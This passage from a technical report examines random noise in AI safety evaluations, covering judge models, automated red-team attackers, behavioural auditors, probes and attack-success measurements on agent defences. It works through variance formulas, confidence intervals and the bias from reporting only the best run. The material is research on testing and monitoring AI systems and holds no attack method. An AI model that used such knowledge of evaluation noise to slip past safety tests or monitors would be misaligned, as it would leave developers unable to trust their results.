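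The network's guide excludes several kinds of test, including red-teaming, tests of AI agents, and tests of a model's propensities, meaning how likely it is to behave in certain ways. The guide therefore does not cover automated attacks or behavioural audits, even though these have more random steps than a multiple-choice test. The network says it may cover these areas in future publications.

European rules may put more pressure on developers than voluntary guidance does. According to the network, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility. Anthropic lists the code among the rules its compliance framework addresses. How much repetition the code will require in practice depends on how regulators interpret "reproducibility". Under one reading, a second run with the same average could be enough, even if many individual verdicts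 changed.

### Princeton's request for a reliability objective

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to make reliability an explicit objective of evaluation alongside capability. NIST's risk framework already treats "Valid and Reliable" as the basis of trustworthy AI, and the comment recommends that the new guidelines put this into practice.

A self-described preliminary study of 14 models, with over 500 benchmark runs, divides reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, the ability to predict failure, and the severity of failures. Overall reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily.

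They argue for repeated runs because a single score can't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Suppose two AI agents each succeed on 70% of tasks. One always fails on the same 30%, while the other has a 70% chance of success on every task. A single run would give both about the same score. Over five runs, the first agent would get the same result every time on all the tasks, and the second on only about 17% of them. A developer can keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but can't do this with the second because it could fail on any task.

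The Princeton researchers run each task five times. They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an optional setting, and to advise against treating a single run as proof of reliable capability.

The request mainly concerns the consistency of the AI system rather than the tool. When a judge scores the runs, variation in its verdicts makes even a perfectly consistent agent look inconsistent. For example, if the judge has a 5% chance of error on each of five identical runs, its verdicts will not all agree on about 23% of tasks. Scoring by fixed rules avoids this problem but can introduce other kinds of error. The Princeton researchers found that wrong answer keys in a customer service benchmark had made agents look overconfident, and that predictability scores improved for nearly all the agents on a checked subset of the tasks.

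They also used a language model to search transcripts for broken rules and rate the severity of each violation. The comment includes no figure for how consistently the model judges the same transcript. They would have to report one under a reliability requirement that also covered the tool.

### What has changed since March 2025

In their March 2025 position paper, *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer and colleagues trace noise through the whole process of testing attacks and defences, from small datasets and inconsistent attack settings to unreliable judges. They argue that the noise can make it impossible to compare two attacks or two defences fairly.

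Official bodies have since adopted several of the remedies, such as documenting settings, validating judges and reporting uncertainty. But their guidance mostly covers capability tests, while the paper is about attacks and safeguards.

Research papers' reporting of tool noise remains patchy, as Anand's audit found. Some of this noise has also become harder to reduce, because testers can no longer set the temperature of the newest Claude judges, and automated audits now generate their own scenarios and conversations.

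### When repetition isn't worth the cost

Beyer and colleagues also acknowledge practical reasons for the field's habits. There is a reasonable case against repeating every test, because repetition uses computing power that could go into a better test. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that lower-budget tests may understate cyber risks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Suppose an agent needs 50 million tokens to complete a cyber attack, and a tester has a budget of 100 million. Ten attempts with 10 million tokens each would all fail, so the result would be consistent but misleading. One attempt with the full budget could reveal the danger.

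Repeating each item a few times may also not settle a close comparison. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* finds that even five to ten responses per item are not enough for many common metrics. A tester who can collect only three responses per item may do better to add new items, which reduces both item noise and call noise.

Large effects need few repeat runs. Suppose a tool's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. If one model's true score is 3 points better than another's, a single run of each will rank them in the wrong order 34% of the time. If the true gap is 50 points, this will almost never happen. The gap between Google's averaged linear probe and its rolling attention probe on long prompts was likewise far too large for a change of seed to reverse.

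How large an effect must be to show up reliably in a single run depends on the tool. In Gros and Gleave's study, the standard deviation between single searches was larger than the 32-point gap between two message layouts. If the rates roughly followed a bell curve, a tester who ran one search per layout would rank the two layouts in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. A developer therefore needs at least one estimate of a tool's noise before deciding that an effect is large enough to skip repeat runs.

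This estimate can cost much less than a second audit. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Suppose an audit has 2,300 conversations of 50,000 tokens each, and the judge reads each conversation once and writes 1,000 tokens about it. At those prices, judging the whole audit again costs about $1,000. If the conversations last 30 turns and both the auditor and the target reread all the earlier text at each turn, producing the conversations costs about $32,000. Discounts for rereading the same text would narrow the gap, but a developer could rejudge only a tenth of the conversations, for about $100.

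Some of the necessary data may already exist. An audit with 2,300 sessions and 1,150 scenarios averages two sessions per scenario. If every scenario has exactly two, and their verdicts differ in 20% of scenarios, the variance between sessions of the same scenario is about half of that, or 0.10. This estimate combines the variation from the auditor, target and judge, and it requires no new sessions, but it can't be used to detect a shift that affects the whole audit.

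Time can limit testing more than money does. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, the card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September and the card for Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. With so little time between releases, a safety team may reasonably choose to investigate a new kind of failure rather than repeat a test that gave a clear result.

A tight schedule is a weaker reason for never repeating the test, because developers can add the results of later runs to a published system card. OpenAI, for example, revised the alignment section of its card for GPT-6 Astra after release. But if a release depends on a small difference, a rerun afterwards is too late to inform the decision.

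## What the cases share, and how to compute an interval that covers the tool

A repeat run is worthwhile only if it resamples the part of the tool that causes most of the uncertainty. For example, rerunning the judge on the same audit transcripts can't show whether the auditor happened to write unusually mild scenarios.

### The eight kinds of tool side by side

| Tool | What a repeat redraws | How the noise reaches the score | What was unstable | What held | Repetition that helps |
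|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness with a judge at its default temperature | The judge's verdicts | Separately for each item | Borderline items | Clear passes and fails | Several calls on borderline items |
| Fixed judge at temperature 0 | Rounding on the server, and with it some verdicts | Separately for each item | Single verdicts, close ranks | Average scores, first place | More items for an average, more calls for a single verdict |
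| Automated attacker | The whole search | Shared by everything one search finds | Number and type of findings | A confirmed failure, as proof that it can happen | New searches |
| Behavioural auditor | Scenarios, conversations and scores | Both separately and shared | Scenarios with middling scores, ranks of similar models | Large gaps between models | New sets of scenarios |
| Probe | Starting weights, sometimes the training data | Shared by every transcript | False alarm rates, results on unfamiliar data | Ranking of familiar examples | Retraining with new seeds |
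| Sparse autoencoder | Starting weights | Shared by the whole dictionary | Which features appear | The tested effect of a given direction | Training more dictionaries |
| Circuit discovery | The prompts | Through the items, then a cutoff | Connections near the cutoff | Most of the excluded connections | New prompts with new wording |
| Training data attribution | The target's starting weights and data order | Shared by all scores from one training run | Ranks of single examples | Effects of whole categories of data | Retraining the target |

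Many of the unstable results were close calls, such as the borderline items in Tamba's test, the models with nearly equal scores in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, and the circuit connections near the cutoff. But automated attackers can produce unstable results that are not close calls. Bhatt and colleagues got 16 findings with one seed and none with another.

Lowering the temperature reduces only the noise from a language model's sampling. It has no bearing on a probe's starting weights.

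For an interval, the third column matters most, since a larger test doesn't average out noise that a whole run shares.

### One design worked through

Suppose a tool flags 10% of a model's answers as harmful, and the three variances in the formula from the first section are

s_item² = 0.065, s_call² = 0.025, s_run² = 0.0009.

These values are invented but plausible. The item and call variances add to 0.09, the variance of a yes-or-no result that is yes 10% of the time. A judge that changes about 5% of its verdicts between runs has a call variance of 0.025. The run variance corresponds to a standard deviation of three percentage points. It may be much smaller for a judge that rescores saved transcripts, and larger for a retrained probe or a new set of audit scenarios.

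With 100 items and one run, the variance of the average is

0.065/100 + 0.025/100 + 0.0009/1 = 0.0018,

and the standard error is its square root, 4.2 percentage points. The usual formula, √(0.1 × 0.9/100), gives 3.0 points because it has no run term.

The table compares this with other ways to use additional verdicts. The last column shows the standard error a tester would get by treating every verdict as independent.

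| Design | Verdicts | Standard error (points) | If all verdicts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, one run | 100 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 100 items, one run, five judge calls per item | 500 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 100 items, five full runs on the same items | 500 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 500 items, one run | 500 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Five runs with 100 new items each | 500 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 items, one run | 1,000 | 3.1 | 0.95 |

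Five judge calls per item barely help, because they reduce only the call term, which was already the smallest. Five full runs also divide the run term by five. Five runs with new items help most, because they reduce all three terms. A tool such as Bloom makes this possible because it can generate new scenarios for each run.

The 1,000-item test has a slightly larger standard error than five runs on 100 items, although it uses twice as many verdicts. Its usual 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.95 = 1.9 points either way, but the real error has a standard deviation of 3.1 points, so the interval contains the true rate only about 45% of the time. The usual interval contains the true rate 83% of the time with 100 items and 15% of the time with 10,000.

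These percentages assume that the error in the average follows a bell curve centred on zero. A systematic bias in the judge would shift the centre away from zero, and the intervals would usually miss the true rate even more often.

### Random draws and deliberate choices

Messing found the same pattern in scores from real judge models. Three models scored 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. Each model scored every match with five versions of the judge's prompt. Messing took the average over all 15 combinations of model and prompt as the true value, then computed ordinary 95% intervals from one combination at a time. With 100 matches, the intervals contained the true value reasonably often, but with 2,000 they contained it only 78% of the time.

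In Messing's tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected intervals would be about two to three times as wide as the usual ones.

Most of the variation that the usual intervals left out came from sources other than chance differences between identical runs. On the safety items, repeated calls with identical settings contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average score. The choice of judge mattered far more, as the first section described. Messing's wider interval therefore accounts for how much the score might change with another reasonable judge and prompt. If a claim covers only one fixed panel of judges, that interval is too wide, and in Messing's simulations it contained the true value 99% to 100% of the time.

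Messing treats items and prompt wordings as random draws from a larger collection, but treats the judge model and its temperature as deliberate choices. Rerunning a test with the same judge does not average out the effect of choosing that judge.

Some choices are mistakes, and a tester should fix them rather than widen the interval to allow for them. For a test on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, Messing wrote five versions of the prompt, but one didn't tell the model to answer with a letter. Many of the responses to that version broke off before they reached an answer. If Messing had kept it and marked those responses wrong, the share of variance due to prompts would have risen from 2.7% to 70%.

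Yorke compared eight versions of a judge's instructions with unchanged reruns to separate the effect of the instructions from chance, as Weng and colleagues did for reworded policies. When the instructions put accuracy first, the share of prompts whose outcome changed was 6.7 percentage points higher than in unchanged reruns. The total score barely moved, so comparing totals would have missed the effect.

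Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents that work at a computer's command line, publishes the kind of intervals Wang criticises, which reflect only repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. Of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on its leaderboard, four have intervals that don't overlap. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between the programs that run the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Messing advises readers to treat intervals based only on reruns as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

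Averaging over choices doesn't have to be very expensive. For the safety test, Messing projects that using three judges with three prompts each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single judge with a single prompt. Increasing to five prompts and making every call eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

### Comparing two models

Safety claims often compare models, for example an old version with a new one. Wang studied the noise in such comparisons using millions of answers to individual questions. Wang calls the variation between a model's answers to the same question "prediction noise", which corresponds to call noise but comes from the target rather than the judge. Wang calls the variation from the choice of questions "data noise", which corresponds to item noise.

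If two models answer the same n questions K times each, the variance of the difference between their scores is

(v_diff + v_A/K + v_B/K)/n.

Here v_A and v_B are the prediction variances of the two models, and v_diff measures how much the gap between the models' chances of success varies across questions. Pairing the answers by question, as in the Petri audit, reduces only the data noise. Collecting more answers per question reduces the prediction noise.

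The two methods therefore work best together. Wang gives approximate figures for two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

| Method | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 | 12 |
| Unpaired, averaging many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
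| Paired, averaging many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

The gain can be larger when the models are closely related. Wang used a test of software repairs to compare two training runs that began from the same saved model. The standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. If the prediction part is 6 units and the data part is 1, a single answer per question gives a total of √(36 + 1) = 6.1 units. Averaging 36 answers per question reduces the prediction part to 1 unit and the total to 1.4, less than a quarter of the original.

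Wang also found a rule of thumb for judging other people's results. With one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score, √(p(1 − p)/n). For two models that each score about 50% on 500 questions, this is 2.2 points, so a lead of 2 points is weak evidence.

All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and it isn't known whether prediction noise dominates in safety tests too. The formula also has no term for a shift that affects a whole run. If one judge scores both models in the same run, a shift that affects them equally cancels out. If each model is scored by a separately trained probe, the shifts won't reliably cancel. When each probe's scores shift with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between the two models has a standard error of at least √(3² + 3²) = 4.2 points, however many questions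 and answers there are.

### The UK institute's model of the grader

The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* summarises the framework mentioned in the previous section for judge models, or autograders. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) set it out in full in *Skewed Score* and show how it can separate chance disagreement between graders from a consistent difference in strictness.

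Suppose people and an autograder score answers from two language models on a scale from 1 to 10. The method assumes that each answer has a position φ on a continuous hidden scale:

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model + (item effect) + (grader–item effect).

The grader variable is +1 for the autograder and −1 for a human, so 2β₁ is the gap between them. Likewise, 2β₂ is the gap between the two language models. The item effect accounts for questions that get high or low scores from everyone, and the grader–item effect accounts for questions on which a particular grader is unusually strict or lenient.

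A series of cutpoints divides the hidden scale into the ten scores. If c is the cutpoint between 6 and 7, the chance of a score of 7 or more is

1/(1 + e^(c − φ)).

With c = 1, an answer at φ = 0 has a 27% chance of scoring at least 7. If the autograder is stricter and places the same answer at φ = −1, the chance falls to 12%. The cutpoints don't have to be evenly spaced, which is useful because the step from 6 to 7 may be much larger for a grader than the step from 9 to 10.

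The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts with a rough range of plausible values for each coefficient and uses the data to narrow that range. If the resulting range for β₁ excludes zero, that is good evidence that the graders differ in strictness.

In one of the paper's examples, two language models answer four questions 25 times each, and several graders score all the answers. By Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, the graders agree less than they would by chance. When Dubois and colleagues remove each grader's average strictness from the predicted scores and recompute alpha, agreement is much better. The graders had disagreed mostly because some were consistently stricter than others. Adjusting the autograder's instructions or scores might therefore have helped, but calling it more often would not have.

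The paper's data are all simulated, so its examples show what the method can detect but not how biased real graders are. No grader in the examples scores the same answer more than once, so the analysis can't distinguish a random verdict from a real disagreement about one answer. To measure variation between runs, a tester would have to repeat the grading and add a term for each run to the equation.

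### From a claim to an interval

A tester can combine these methods in six steps:

1. Fix the claim before the test. It may concern only the tested items or all similar situations, and one trained probe or any probe trained the same way. If it covers only the tested items, the item term drops out. The tester should also decide how large a difference would matter, because with enough repeats even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.
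2. List what the tool draws at random, and check that a repeat really draws it again.
3. Run a small pilot with repeats at each level. This can mean sending some saved transcripts to the judge several times, then running the whole tool several times on the same items.
4. Estimate the item, call and run variances from the pilot.
5. Spend the rest of the budget on whatever reduces the largest term in the formula.
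6. Report the average, the interval, the sources of variation it covers and the score from every run.

Listing all the random draws is hard. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) tested attacks on AI agents. On a server that handles requests in batches, a new seed changed 6.7% to 15.1% of the verdicts across four agents. But rerunning with the same seed changed 1.4% to 6.3%, so some of the apparent effect of the seed came from the server.

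The study also varied the hash seed, an easily overlooked setting that can affect the order in which a program lists things. On one machine, switching between two hash seeds changed 3.8% of the verdicts for Llama 3.1 70B and 5.3% for Gemma 3 27B, while an exact rerun on the same copy of the model changed none.

A pilot can be small. In a guide, Messing suggests at least 30 items, three prompt wordings and five repeats, or about 450 calls. The pilot should use a target similar to the one in the full test, since a model that passes nearly everything may have fewer borderline items than one that often fails.

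Suppose a pilot runs the whole tool five times on the same 100 items and flags 6, 8, 10, 11 and 15 answers, for an average of 10%. Five runs form ten pairs, so there are 1,000 comparisons between two verdicts on the same item, and 52 of them disagree. The tester can now write three equations:

- Half the disagreement rate is s_call² + s_run² = 0.026.
- The variance of the five run scores is s_run² + s_call²/100 = 0.00115.
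- The variance between items within a run is s_item² + s_call² = 0.09.

Solving them gives s_call² = 0.025, s_run² = 0.0009 and s_item² = 0.065, the values in the earlier example.

The equations subtract noise from lower levels because the raw spread always includes it. Here call noise accounts for about a fifth of the variance between the run scores. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same problem in estimating how much models differ in ability, where errors in the estimates make the models look more different than they are. In one of Wang's tests, with five answers per question, leaving out the correction produced errors of about 70% in the estimated data variance, even with 2,000 questions. The subtraction can produce a negative variance by chance. Testers normally replace it with zero, but that zero doesn't prove the noise is absent.

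With five runs on 100 items, the formula gives a standard error of 3.0 points. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of the run variance, the multiplier should be slightly larger than 1.96, and Satterthwaite's approximation, a standard correction, gives 2.02. The 95% interval is then 10% plus or minus 6 points, about 4% to 16%.

The interval from a single run would have depended heavily on which run it was. The usual formula gives about 1% to 11% for the run with six flagged answers and about 8% to 22% for the run with 15.

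The tester can also use the estimates to design the full test. Suppose the tester can collect 5,000 verdicts. Fifty runs on the same 100 items would give a standard error of 2.6 points, because the item noise would remain. Five runs on 1,000 items would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points. In Messing's test on MMLU, where differences between questions were the largest source of variance, asking every question three times led to errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those of a design based on the estimated variances.

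The report should also count missing results. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, one test of a defence had 400 cases, of which only 329 gave a conclusive result. The attack succeeded in 120 of these, or 36%. Depending on the outcomes of the other 71, the success rate over all 400 cases could be from 30.0% to 47.8%. Repeating the conclusive cases would not narrow that range.

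### Few runs

If every run uses new items, the tester can compute an interval directly from the run averages without estimating the variances separately, as in the earlier example with three Bloom suites. The table shows the multiplier in that calculation for different numbers of runs, along with the 95% interval for the true standard deviation as a multiple of the estimate.

| Runs | Multiplier | True standard deviation |
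|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 0.45 to 32 times the estimate |
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.52 to 6.3 times |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.60 to 2.9 times |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.69 to 1.8 times |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.76 to 1.5 times |

Two runs are enough to reveal a large problem, such as scores of 5% and 40%, but two similar scores are weak evidence of stability. Going from two runs to five helps far more than going from 10 to 20. With a single run, the tester has to either estimate run noise from earlier tests of the same tool or state that the interval leaves it out.

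### No observed failures

When no run flags anything, the three equations give zero for every variance. The tester then needs the Wilson interval from the first section, which is 0% to 3.7% for no failures in 100 tests.

Five runs on the same 100 items don't count as 500 separate tests, because repeating the items can't reveal failures on a rare kind of request that they don't include. With 500 different items and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.8%, provided that no shift affecting all the items in a run makes the whole run miss failures.

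A tool can also report zero failures because it misses them. To check, the tester can mix in some transcripts with known failures and see how many the tool catches. If it catches 70%, an upper limit of 3.7% on flagged answers becomes 3.7%/0.7 = 5.3% for real failures. If a probe retrained with another seed catches only 40%, the limit for that probe is 9.3%. Both limits are calculated as if the catch rate were known exactly, so a real report would also have to allow for its uncertainty.

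### Reporting the best run

Publishing only the best of several runs makes a result look better than it is, as does choosing the best of several probe seeds on test data. In the pilot example, the run scores have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so the lowest of five runs would be about 4 points below the average. A developer who published only that run would report a harmful rate of about 6% instead of 10%.

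Messing estimated this inflation for a case from Chatbot Arena, where 27 private variants of Meta's Llama 4 competed before the model's launch and only the best score became public. The best of 27 equally good variants would score about two standard deviations above the average. If one judge with one prompt had scored the 4,676 matches in Messing's data, picking the best of the 27 would have added 56 points to the model's rating on Arena's Elo scale. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would have reduced the gain to 32 points.

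More matches would not have solved the problem, because they reduce the noise from sampling matches but not the noise from relying on one judge and one prompt. With 3,464 votes per model, a typical number at launch, Messing projects a gain of 41 points with the single judge and prompt, but only 7 when results are averaged over judges and prompts.

A developer can make the same mistake without meaning to hide anything. Suppose a release requires a harmful rate of 7% or less, and the model's average on the test items is 10%. With a standard deviation of 3.4 points, a single run would pass about 19% of the time. If the developer reruns the test after each failure and stops at the first pass, the chance of passing within five runs is about 65%. The developer can prevent this by choosing the number of runs in advance and using their average.
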